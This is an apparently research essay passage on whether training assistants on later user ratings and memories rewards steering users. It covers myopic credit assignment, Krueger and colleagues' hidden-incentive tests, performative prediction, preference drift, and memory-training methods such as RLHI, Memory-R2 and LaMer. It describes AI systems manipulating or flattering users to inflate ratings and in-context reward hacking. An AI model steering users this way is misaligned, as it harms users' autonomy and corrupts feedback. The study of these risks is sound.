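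The objection is right that carry-over isn't bad in itself. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran go further, citing cases where institutions deliberately shape what people want, such as moral education and public health work on smoking. Li and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which can benefit people by giving them good reasons to change their minds, from manipulation, which exploits a weakness or hides its purpose.

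But the comparison with a tutor is incomplete, because we judge tutors by more than their students' satisfaction. Students also take an exam, which the tutor usually doesn't mark, and other people can hear whether they speak French. An assistant trained on later user ratings would get the same credit for the 0.9 whether the user had learned something or had become easier to please.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine how someone the assistant hasn't influenced would judge the later conversation. A stranger told about the three-hour commute would also prefer advice that takes it into account, but would have no reason to prefer advice that flatters the user. This test works well for facts and skills but less well for tastes. If an assistant has helped someone discover opera, a stranger who hates opera might think its recommendations had got worse. Carroll and colleagues examine a related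 idea, scoring the system by the preferences the person would have had without it. That gives the system no credit for any improvement in preferences it made possible, though such an improvement may be what a student wanted from a tutor.

### Why the reward alone may not separate help from manipulation

Carroll and colleagues give a second example of the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge gets her exercising and energized. Once energized, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired.

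These numbers, actions and transitions are the same as Bob's. An objective that uses only this information has to treat the two cases alike, so if it favours nudging Diana, it also favours converting Bob. Many people would accept nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, though nudging someone who has asked for peace could also be paternalistic. The cases differ in what the numbers stand for, which isn't part of the reward.

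A full account of what Bob and Diana care about might distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on incomplete information, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice. That doubt seems well founded for a chat assistant, because a thumbs-up contains very little information and comes from the user as they are at that moment.

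Another reply is that natural Bob would score the conversion much lower than −100 if he really minded it. But then influenced Bob could raise his own scores, and natural Bob could lower his again, with no obvious place to stop. Adding the two sets of scores also requires a common scale, and it isn't clear what would determine that scale.

Adding up scores can even favour an action that the person likes less than the alternative in every state of mind. In a chat version of another of the paper's examples, a sceptical user gives a plain answer 5 and a charming one 0. A charming answer makes the user more generous, so the next answer gets 25 if it is plain and 20 if it is charming. A plain answer makes the user sceptical again. In either mood the user prefers the plain answer by five points. Yet three plain answers earn 15 in total, while two charming answers followed by a plain one earn 0 +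 20 + 25 = 45, because each charming answer makes the user score the next one more generously.

A stricter objective, one of the eight, allows a policy only if the person would think it at least as good as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. That rules out the charm and protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the couch, because she objects when she is tired. To apply this objective, a developer would need to know how the user would judge the same answer in other states of mind, which ordinary ratings don't provide.

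Knowing how a change came about would help more. Li and colleagues suggest asking whether an assistant repeatedly hides alternatives, exploits worries the user shared earlier, or steers the user towards an undisclosed goal. Someone with access to the conversations and stored notes could look for all of these, but couldn't identify any of them from a score of 0.9.

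## Does scoring one conversation at a time prevent influence on later ones?

Scoring one conversation at a time removes the reward for influencing later ones if training uses fresh conversations and credits each response only with its own conversation's score. Even then, a model can change its users without being rewarded for it, and later be trained on conversations with those users. When developers pool ratings from several model versions, the scores can also reflect the later benefits of influence.

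### The part of the update that myopic training leaves out

Developers commonly train language models with policy gradients, which change the probability of each sampled response in proportion to a multiplier based on reward. Let x_k be the text the model receives in conversation k, including any saved notes, and let π(a_k | x_k) be the probability it gives to response a_k. The gradient ∇ log π(a_k | x_k) is the direction in which to move the model's weights to raise that probability. If training credits each conversation with its own reward r_k, the average update is

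G_own = E[ Σ_k ∇ log π(a_k | x_k) · r_k ],

where E averages over conversations that the current policy produces. If training also credits each conversation with all the later rewards, up to the last conversation K, the average update is

G_all = E[ Σ_k ∇ log π(a_k | x_k) · (r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_K) ].

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the carry-over term:

C = E[ Σ_k ∇ log π(a_k | x_k) · (r_(k+1) + … + r_K) ].

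If conversations are independent, C is zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so making one response more likely makes others less likely, and the gradients average to zero over the policy's possible responses. Multiplying them all by a later reward that doesn't depend on the response keeps the average at zero. If a_k changes m_(k+1), later rewards depend on the response and C is generally not zero. G_own still omits C because r_(k+1) never multiplies the gradient for a_k.

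In the earlier example, the awkward steering answer scores 0.6 today and a plain answer scores 0.7. Suppose steering also adds 0.3 to the score of whatever answer comes next time, so that steering again scores 0.9 and a plain answer scores 1.0. Suppose too that the policy chooses each answer half the time, with one weight θ (in the standard logistic form) that makes steering more likely as it grows. With per-conversation credit, the first conversation pushes θ by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.025 on average, so steering becomes less likely. Crediting the first answer with its effect on the next score would add 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.075, making the total push +0.05 and steering more likely.

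With per-conversation credit, the high score in the second conversation multiplies only the second answer's gradient, so it doesn't strengthen the habit that led to it either. The same is true in Carlsmith's example of the agent that makes one choice a day. A plain answer to the now-generous user scores 1.0 and steering scores 0.9, so the second update pushes against steering too.

This argument depends on the samples being "on-policy", meaning that the current policy produced them. The model's only information about how generous a user has become comes from clues in x_k. When the current policy draws its answer at random, among users with the same input, generous users are as likely to get a plain answer as anyone else, so neither kind of answer gets a disproportionate share of generous raters.

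Some researchers use the longer sum on purpose. LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), trains an agent on several attempts at a task and credits early attempts with later rewards, so that the agent explores first and then uses what it learned. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a simulation study of approval decisions and long-term fairness, compares two learners that have the same network, optimizer and discount factor but estimate the gradient differently. The first treats the population's behaviour as fixed, so its gradient leaves out each decision's effect on every later state and reward, which the second includes.

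### Testing whether short-sighted learners stay short-sighted

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners that should ignore later gains do ignore them. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard or through bad luck, so the researchers made their tests simple enough that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour.

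In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current step is therefore zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step instead of having variance σ². A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from it on the next step, so it lowers the total expected error whenever σ² is above 0.25. A learner passes if it keeps predicting values near zero.

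The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperation stands for any behaviour that gives up reward now for more later, as the steering answer does. A myopic agent should defect because it considers only the immediate reward, so defecting counts as a pass.

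The plain learners passed both tests. In the dilemma, the plain learner was a policy gradient method with a discount factor of zero, which is a small-scale version of G_own. Its success supports the argument above in a setting where today's action determines tomorrow's starting conditions.

Krueger and colleagues then put ordinary training inside an outer loop that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners were as myopic as before, but large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations and smaller values of T.

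An outer loop can reward later gains by measuring performance over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues used a policy gradient method as the outer loop and gave it the total reward over T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1. But population-based training, which used only the reward from the last step of each interval, produced cooperation even when T was 1. They suggest that it picks up a correlation: an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to have a higher score.

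A case with five learners, adapted from their appendix, shows how this can happen. All five cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so the loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. Soon both defectors are playing against their own earlier defections and scoring −1/2, so the loop replaces them with copies of the cooperators. Cooperation survived even though no step of the process added up rewards over time.

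To counter this, the researchers tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. With 100 learners and 100 copies, an agent that cooperates improves the score of the competitor that arrives next instead of its own. In both tests, swapping brought behaviour back to nearly the level of the plain learners. The main exception was in populations of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

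### A short-sighted method that sometimes failed

Q-learning failed the dilemma without an outer loop. This method keeps an estimate of each action's value, usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other. Krueger and colleagues set its discount factor to zero, so later rewards didn't enter the estimates. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect.

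But an agent that has been defecting for a while mostly receives −1/2, the reward for defecting after a defection. One that has been cooperating mostly receives 0, the reward for cooperating after cooperation. The estimates mix rewards from these different periods, so cooperation can come to look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. The behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but context swapping eliminated it.

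The failure appeared only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the favourable state. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting the discount factor to zero does not by itself prevent the failure. Q-learning never credited an action with a later reward, but its average reward for cooperation included the benefit of good conditions that earlier cooperation had created.

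### Pooling ratings from different model versions

The same correlation could arise in a chat company's rating logs. This is a deduction from invented numbers, not an experimental finding. Suppose a company runs a plain version and a steering version of its assistant and assigns 100 users to each for three conversations. The scores from the earlier example are now approval rates. A plain answer gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time and a steering answer 60%, and either rate rises by 30 percentage points if the user's previous answer was a steering one.

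| Version | First conversation | Second | Third | Total thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| Steering | 60 | 90 | 90 | 240 |

If the company trains its next model to imitate the 450 approved answers, 53% of the examples will be steering answers, although these were only half of what users saw. Each answer got credit only for its own rating, but in the second and third conversations the steering version was answering users it had already made more generous.

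A reward model trained on this log would have the same problem. Without information about each user's history, it would predict 80% approval for steering answers and 70% for plain ones. A perfectly myopic policy trained on those scores would then learn to steer, even though it was optimized over only one conversation at a time, because each conversation's score would include the effects of earlier ones.

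Now suppose the company picks a version at random for every conversation. From the second conversation on, half the people getting each kind of answer got a steering answer in the previous one. Over the three conversations, plain answers get 70, 85 and 85 thumbs-up, and steering answers get 60, 75 and 75. The totals are now 240 for plain and 210 for steering, the reverse of before, even though users react in the same way.

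The leak occurs only if the steering version keeps steering in later conversations. If it steered once and then answered plainly, most of its highly rated examples would be plain answers. Side-by-side comparisons also avoid the problem, because the same person judges both answers at the same time and is equally generous to each. The risk is therefore greatest with thumbs-up ratings from returning users who stay on one version.

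### Drift without reward

Fresh samples and correct credit prevent this leak, but they don't keep users from changing. Suppose 55 of an assistant's 100 users like gentle comments on their work and 45 like blunt ones. People rate the style they like 0.8 and the other style 0.5, so gentle comments average 0.665 and blunt ones 0.635. Myopic training therefore makes the assistant gentler. Ten of the users who preferred blunt comments then get used to gentle ones and start to prefer them. In the next round, gentle comments average 0.695 and blunt ones 0.605. The advantage of gentle comments has tripled from 0.03 to 0.09, although no update credited a gentle comment with changing anyone's taste.

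This kind of drift isn't directed towards any particular taste. If 55 users had preferred blunt comments at the start, the assistant and its users could have drifted the other way. A method that rewarded carry-over between conversations would instead favour whichever taste was easiest to satisfy later, even if few people had it at first.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research on predictions that influence the thing they predict. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a possible replacement, and D(φ) the data that people generate while φ is in use. The error of θ after its release splits into two parts:

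Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They call reducing the first part learning, which means doing well under current conditions, and reducing the second part steering, which means moving people towards conditions where the error is smaller. This split closely resembles the one between today's score and later scores. A developer who repeatedly retrains on the latest data optimizes only the first part each time, but every release still moves the population.

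If the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to the model, repeated retraining converges on a "performatively stable" model, which best fits the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in that data counts against the model. A different model might still do better once people had adjusted to it. In a simple economic model they review, a company's ability to personalize its predictions also increases its power to steer people.

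Reinforcement learning has its own version of this theory. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers users of recommenders and chatbots who adapt slowly, so their current behaviour depends partly on their past behaviour. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) defines stability by comparing a policy with its rivals in the environment that the current policy created. A rival "does not receive its own performative effect", so the test ignores how people would change under it. Mandal also constructs a case in which no policy, or random mixture of policies, is fully stable in this sense, so retraining may have no stable point to reach.

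Researchers in this field often treat stable policies as second best. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls them suboptimal and looks for policies that account for their own effect on the environment. In the experiments of *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024), an ordinary policy gradient settled on a stable policy that did significantly worse than the optimal one. That gap is lost performance for a company, but part of it may protect users, because myopic training misses some of the gains that come from changing people.

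Simulations suggest that drift in users' tastes can be smaller than deliberate steering would cause and still matter. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A long-horizon recommender pushed tastes towards a single spot, and a myopic one pushed them the same way, but less far. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On a measure of unwanted change, the long-horizon system scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a system with a penalty for shifting tastes. These results depend on the assumed model of how people change.

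### Drift in language models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe this loop mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One language model learns from N − 1 users while they learn from it. The model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁ relative to its own, and each user gives the model's belief a weight λ₂. Users treat the model as an independent source even though its belief partly comes from them, so they count the same evidence more than once. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group's beliefs almost surely fail to settle on the truth.

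With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. That doesn't make the outcome inevitable for a popular assistant, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues add that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, though, a model that learns from one user creates an echo chamber only if λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, so either the user or the model must give the other's view more weight than its own. That condition is demanding, but a user who relies heavily on an assistant might meet it.

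They also analysed 837,989 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at all three changes of model version they could test. This would fit a loop in which each version learns from people whom earlier versions influenced. But when they followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures fell by a statistically significant amount, and they don't know what caused the drops. Over the whole period, variety on the main measure fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The evidence for drift in real chat use is weak. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), the complete loop, in which people's AI-shaped writing trains the next systems, has not been studied.

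Periodically retraining a reward model on new ratings may not correct the drift. Carroll and colleagues point out that once someone's preferences have become locked in, the person may ask for more of the same. Some feedback loops also operate entirely while the model is in use, so changing how training assigns credit can't remove them. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues describe how a model's outputs can affect what it reads next and lead it to cause harmful side effects while pursuing a goal. One of their examples is an agent that retrieves its earlier tweets while trying to increase engagement.

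### Drift and selection in a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment combines drift with an outer loop. They simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender predicts what a visitor will click and puts one type of article at the top. The visitor's interest in that type always rises. Users of the visitor's type become more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interests them. The simulated site can therefore change both its users' interests and the mix of users.

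Change was built into the simulation, so it occurred even with ordinary training. To test whether an outer loop would increase it, the researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, which selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy improved faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

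Better recommenders might change users more simply because they are better, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change in users than ordinary training was when accuracy was above 60%, and with less change below that level. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. The results held when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users changed faster than their interests, so they may not carry over to other sites.

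Context swapping didn't work here. With population-based training, it had no notable effect on how much users changed, and without that training, it hampered learning. The copies of the site started with identical users, but those users became different over time, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience could be poorly suited to the next. In the dilemma, every copy had the same rules, so an agent lost nothing by moving. Returning chat users are more like the news site's audiences, which makes swapping harder to use with assistants.

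### How far the tests apply to chat assistants

All three experiments used toy systems. The policy gradient agent in the dilemma had a single adjustable number, and the recommender was a small network with one hidden layer. None of the learners could read notes about a user or reason about the effects a reply would have next week. The tests show that a learning method can hide or reveal an incentive, but they don't measure how often this happens in training a large language model. A company that chooses between model versions by how many users return also adds an outer loop, but with far fewer rounds of selection than in the simulations.

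Language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026 resemble these tests but don't repeat them. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximize its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It learned to defect and became more selfish on other tests of social preferences. But its opponent was a separate, cooperative player, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would give up reward to improve its own later starting conditions.

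Research on learning across episodes also leaves this open. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), an agent keeps the full record of its earlier attempts in its input, much as an assistant might keep notes. But the environment resets before each attempt, so earlier actions can change what the agent knows but not the conditions it starts from. LaMer rewards early attempts for later success, so it can't show whether crediting each attempt only with its own result would have hidden that incentive. A direct test would let a language model's replies change how a simulated user rates later conversations, credit each conversation only with its own rating, and check whether the model still learned to accept lower ratings early on in exchange for higher ones later.

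## Do methods that train on remembered conversations reward carry-over?

Most published methods don't reward carry-over, at least as researchers have used them so far. Training can reward a model for steering a user only if the model's own behaviour helped to create a later conversation and some of that conversation's score counts towards the earlier behaviour. Many methods learn from chats that another model had, so nothing the trained model does can affect the people in them. Many also score one response at a time. Methods that teach a model to write its own memories do have to pass later scores back to earlier actions, but researchers have applied them to fixed dialogues and questions with known answers, so there is no user to steer.

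### Learning from another model's conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) propose training assistants on ordinary conversations instead of comparisons by paid raters. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, or RLHI. They start from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. A language model condenses each user's past chats into a persona, a short description of what that person tends to want, such as answers with numbers and concrete evidence.

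One version of RLHI trains on users' complaints. About 27% of the user messages in WildChat repeat a request while saying or hinting what was wrong with the last answer, and only about 1% express praise. When a user asks for more detail, for example, the model rewrites its answer with more detail, and training treats the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. In the other version, which doesn't require a complaint, the model writes 64 answers to a request and a reward model with the persona in its input scores them. Training then treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

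Both versions use a form of direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy from pairs of responses. Let x be the conversation so far, p the persona, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. Training maximizes the average of

log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p) ) ] ).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how sharply training separates the two responses. The logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The expression rises when the policy makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely than the starting model did. Both responses answer the same message under the same persona, so the formula does not depend on how the user came to have that persona.

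The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked OpenAI's o3 to compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users. The judge looked at how well each answer fitted the user's persona, and also picked an overall winner:

| Model | Wins on fit to persona | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Trained with rewards that ignore personas | 54.2% | 48.4% |
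| RLHI with rewrites | 62.5% | 54.9% |

Both trained models in the table had a persona in their input during the test. In a separate study, ten people preferred the two RLHI versions to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. Training on personas therefore makes a model better at personalizing.

But it doesn't reward the model for shaping anyone. Suppose one of the WildChat users relied on ChatGPT a little more each month. The April messages would reflect what ChatGPT wrote in March. When Llama trains on the March conversation, its new answer can't change what the user typed in April or what the persona says. The team replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with answers generated by Llama but kept the users' messages. In the earlier notation, m_(k+1) doesn't depend on a_k in this data. Adding up the scores of several conversations wouldn't reward the model for shaping users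 either, because the later scores would be the same whatever the model answered first.

The method can still pass on ChatGPT's influence. If ChatGPT got someone used to flattery, the persona may include a preference for it, and training then rewards Llama for flattery.

### Repeating the method on the model's own users

Jin and colleagues recommend running RLHI in a loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations. They expect major gains over training on their fixed data. The user and the persona would then both depend on the model's earlier answers.

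The formula would still compare two responses to one message, so no later score would strengthen an earlier answer, and the update would still lack the carry-over term from the gradient comparison. But the drift without reward described earlier could still happen, and the persona would add to it. If a user gets used to answers without caveats, the next persona includes a dislike of caveats, and the reward model then ranks careful answers lowest for everyone with a similar persona.

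Some details of RLHI would matter more if a model were trained in a loop on conversations with its own users than they did with old ChatGPT logs. The version that learns from complaints can't fix a fault that a user has come to accept, because that user no longer objects to it. One of the quality filters discards rewrites that score worse than the original, but the scores come from the reward model that uses the persona. The team also kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. In a loop, that rule would favour people who keep coming back, whatever their reason.

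### Invented users and real judges

*PersonaMem-v2* also puts a long history in the input and scores one answer, but its users are invented. GPT-5 wrote chats for 1,000 personas whose preferences mostly come out indirectly, for example in the text of an email that the user wants polished. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer a final question given up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of history. They rewarded it for choosing the right multiple-choice option, or for writing an open answer that GPT-5 judges rated as reflecting the known preference.

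The trained model answered 53.8% of the multiple-choice questions and 56.0% of the open ones correctly, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for the much larger GPT-5-Chat. The histories and preferences existed before training began, so the model could not change them.

These methods assume that people want answers that reflect their history. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 participants, who built profiles from their ChatGPT accounts and added recent life events. They compared pairs of answers to real questions they had asked. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine of the participant's memories in its input and one with none.

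With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions told the model to use memories wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe everyday chats.

Automatic graders chose the answer with memories far more often than the participants did. Where participants had a clear preference, they chose it 45.0% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a standard reward model with access to the memories chose it 81.1% of the time.

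The researchers built their own reward model, R(q, y, M), which scores a response y given the question q and the memories M. It weighs twelve features, including whether the memories are relevant and whether the answer assumes more about the user than the evidence supports. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 58.1% for the language model judge. That is close to the 73.9% rate at which participants agreed with their own clear judgments when they repeated them three days later. However, length and the number of headings had the largest weights, so the model has partly learned what people like in any answer.

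No one has yet trained an assistant with this reward model. Doing so would reward the assistant for using existing memories well in a single response, but not for having saved them. The choice of grader still affects carry-over, because one that overvalues memory will train an assistant to bring old notes into more answers. A misleading note will then do more damage.

### Why writing a memory is different

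A developer can score an answer as soon as the model gives it, but a note saved afterwards has no effect on that answer. Suppose an assistant finishes helping with the resignation letter and then saves either "User is planning to resign" or "User has a three-hour commute". The user rates the conversation the same in both cases. But when the user asks about a job offer a week later, only the note about the commute helps.

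In the notation from the start, the first bracket is today's difference in score. It is zero for the two notes, so all their value is in the second bracket. Training that credits each conversation only with its own score therefore can't teach the model which note to save. If saving a note takes time or has any other drawback, such training will even discourage it. A developer who wants a model to learn note-writing from results has to use a cross-conversation return, which myopic training leaves out.

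A note can also be scored immediately, without waiting for its results in later conversations. *DeltaMem* (2026) describes a system that compares the memory after each session with a reference version that a model has generated. But the notes can then be only as good as the reference, and the model that generates it has to predict what will be useful.

Determining which notes contributed to later results is also difficult. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out long research tasks, calls this credit assignment a fundamental obstacle because one final outcome must be traced back through a long series of decisions about memory. The training methods below assign credit with increasing precision.

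### Memory-R1 and Mem-α

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. For each new piece of information, a memory manager adds, updates or deletes a note, or does nothing. An answer agent uses the notes to answer questions. In the paper's example, a speaker adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. Without special training, a manager mistakes this for a contradiction and deletes the note about Buddy. The trained manager updates the note to include both dogs.

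To train the manager, the researchers apply its edit to a partly built memory and pass the result to an answer agent whose weights they keep fixed. The manager's reward is 1 if the agent's answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The question comes right after the edit instead of several sessions later. But the reward still depends on another agent's later answer, so this is a compressed form of cross-conversation credit.

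Memory-R1 needed only 152 training questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 62.7 out of 100 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues that span many sessions, with a language model as judge. Mem0, a memory system that chooses its edits without such training, scored 45.7.

Where Memory-R1 scores a single edit, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, score a whole series. Their model reads a history piece by piece and edits its memory after each piece. The memory consists of a summary of at most 512 tokens, a list of facts and a list of dated events. At the end, a fixed system answers questions from the finished memory. The reward for the edits made at step t is

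reward_t = correct answers + valid format_t + w₁ · brevity + w₂ · sound content_t,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The terms marked t belong to that step alone. The scores for correct answers and brevity come from the finished memory, and every step receives the same value.

If the model makes ten rounds of edits and the final memory supports 80% of the answers, all ten rounds get 0.8 for correctness. A round that saved a crucial fact gets no more reward than one that saved nothing useful, unless the check on content detects the difference. Over many histories, useful edits will still coincide with higher scores on average, so the model can learn. It trained on histories of up to 30,000 tokens and could then handle ones of over 400,000. The researchers had no realistic test for cases where new information contradicts old notes, so they left them out, although these cases matter most when a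 user has changed.

*PersonaMem-v2* includes a second, similar method for preferences. The model reads a history in eight parts and keeps a memory of about 2,000 tokens, which it updates after each part, before it sees the final question. Training then applies the final answer's score to all eight updates. This method scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions and 60.7% on open ones, slightly better than reading the whole history at once. It comes closest to what an assistant's memory does, since the model has to guess which facts about a person will help it please that person later.

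### How Memory-R2 assigns credit

Giving every edit the same score becomes a problem when a dialogue has many sessions. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Memory-R1, traces this problem to a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO runs the model several times on the same input and strengthens whatever the better-than-average runs did. The comparison is fair only if the runs face the same conditions. When the model has a memory, the conditions soon differ between runs, because "memory turns the agent's past actions into part of its future environment". This is a failure of episode independence, although *Memory-R2* treats it as an engineering problem, not a safety problem.

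Suppose run A saves a note about the speaker's dog Buddy in session 2 and run B does not. In session 5, both runs save the same note about a second dog, Scout. When later asked how many dogs the speaker has, only run A answers correctly. GRPO then strengthens run A's session 5 edit and weakens run B's, even though the two edits are identical.

Memory-R2 combines two kinds of score to reduce this problem. Both use a function R(M, Q), which measures how well a memory M supports answers to a set of questions Q, minus a penalty if the memory is too long. Q_t is the set of questions whose evidence comes from session t.

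For the global score, the model goes through the entire dialogue several times. If run i ends with the memory M_T^i after the last session T, its edits in session t receive

global score = R(M_T^i, Q_t).

So each session gets its own score, based on the questions about it. The formula uses the final memory, so an edit gets credit only if its information remains after all the later edits. The runs may still have reached session t with different memories, as in the dog example.

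For the local score, the researchers pick some sessions at random. They take the memory that one run had just before session t and repeat only that session several times from there. If repeat j leaves the memory M_t^j, its edits receive

local score = R(M_t^j, Q_t).

All the repeats start from the same notes, so any difference between their scores comes from what happened in session t. In the example, every repeat of session 5 would start with the note about Buddy, so their scores could differ only because of how the assistant handled Scout.

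In both cases, training subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Edits become more likely when the result is positive and less likely when it is negative. The local score gives cleaner feedback on one session, while the global score keeps the model from saving notes that soon get lost.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just two LoCoMo conversations. Memory-R2 scored 50.6 and Memory-R1 scored 43.1 on word overlap with the correct answers. The researchers also compared their method with plain GRPO, using a larger answer agent. Plain GRPO lowered the score from 49.7 to 46.6 and raised the share of required evidence missing from memory from 6.7% to 10.2%.

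Learning directly from credit that spans many sessions was difficult. The full method trains on 8 sessions at first, then 16, then 32. When training started with 32, the score rose to 47 and then fell to 27, because early mistakes corrupted the memory that later sessions depended on. Assigning credit across dozens of conversations is therefore possible, but it takes effort, and a developer is unlikely to do it by accident.

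### What keeps these methods from rewarding steering

The dialogues and the correct answers in all these experiments are fixed. An edit changes n_k, the stored notes, but it can't change u_k, the state of the user's mind, because the speakers' next lines already exist. A note that the speaker has two dogs earns a reward because it is true, and no edit can earn a reward by making the speaker easier to please.

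This protection comes from the data and the questions, since training already assigns credit across conversations. If a developer replaced the known answers with the user's next few ratings, a note like the earlier "User prefers brief answers without caveats" could receive more reward than an accurate one, without any change to the training formula.

Memory-R2's method of dividing credit would be hard to use with ratings because it relies on knowing which session contains the evidence for each question. A thumbs-up in session 20 has no such label, so a developer would probably have to divide the credit among all the earlier sessions or guess which ones led to it. Either approach could credit a remark in session 3 that made the user more dependent.

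The memory managers in these experiments don't write replies to users. In ChatGPT's original memory and Claude's current one, the same model writes both the reply and the note, which creates a further risk. If a developer trained the model's whole output on later results, rewarding a good note would also reinforce the reply that came with it. The developer would have to separate the two parts so that the reply was trained only on its immediate results.

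### Rewarding early attempts for later success

LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, credits early attempts with later rewards on purpose. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, and an action in attempt n receives the credit

G_n = g_n + γ g_(n+1) + γ² g_(n+2),

where g_n is the reward from the rest of that attempt, and g_(n+1) and g_(n+2) are the rewards from the next two, if they take place. The discount factor γ is 0.6 by default. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Training rewards the reflection for the result of the next attempt, so the model learns to write notes to itself from their later results.

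The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, on MineSweeper, and on Webshop, a simulated online store. They compared LaMer with several methods that reward each attempt separately. The figures below show how often the agent had succeeded after one, two and three attempts, with the strongest of those other methods for comparison:

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
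|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Sokoban | Separate rewards | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| MineSweeper | Separate rewards | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Webshop | Separate rewards | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |

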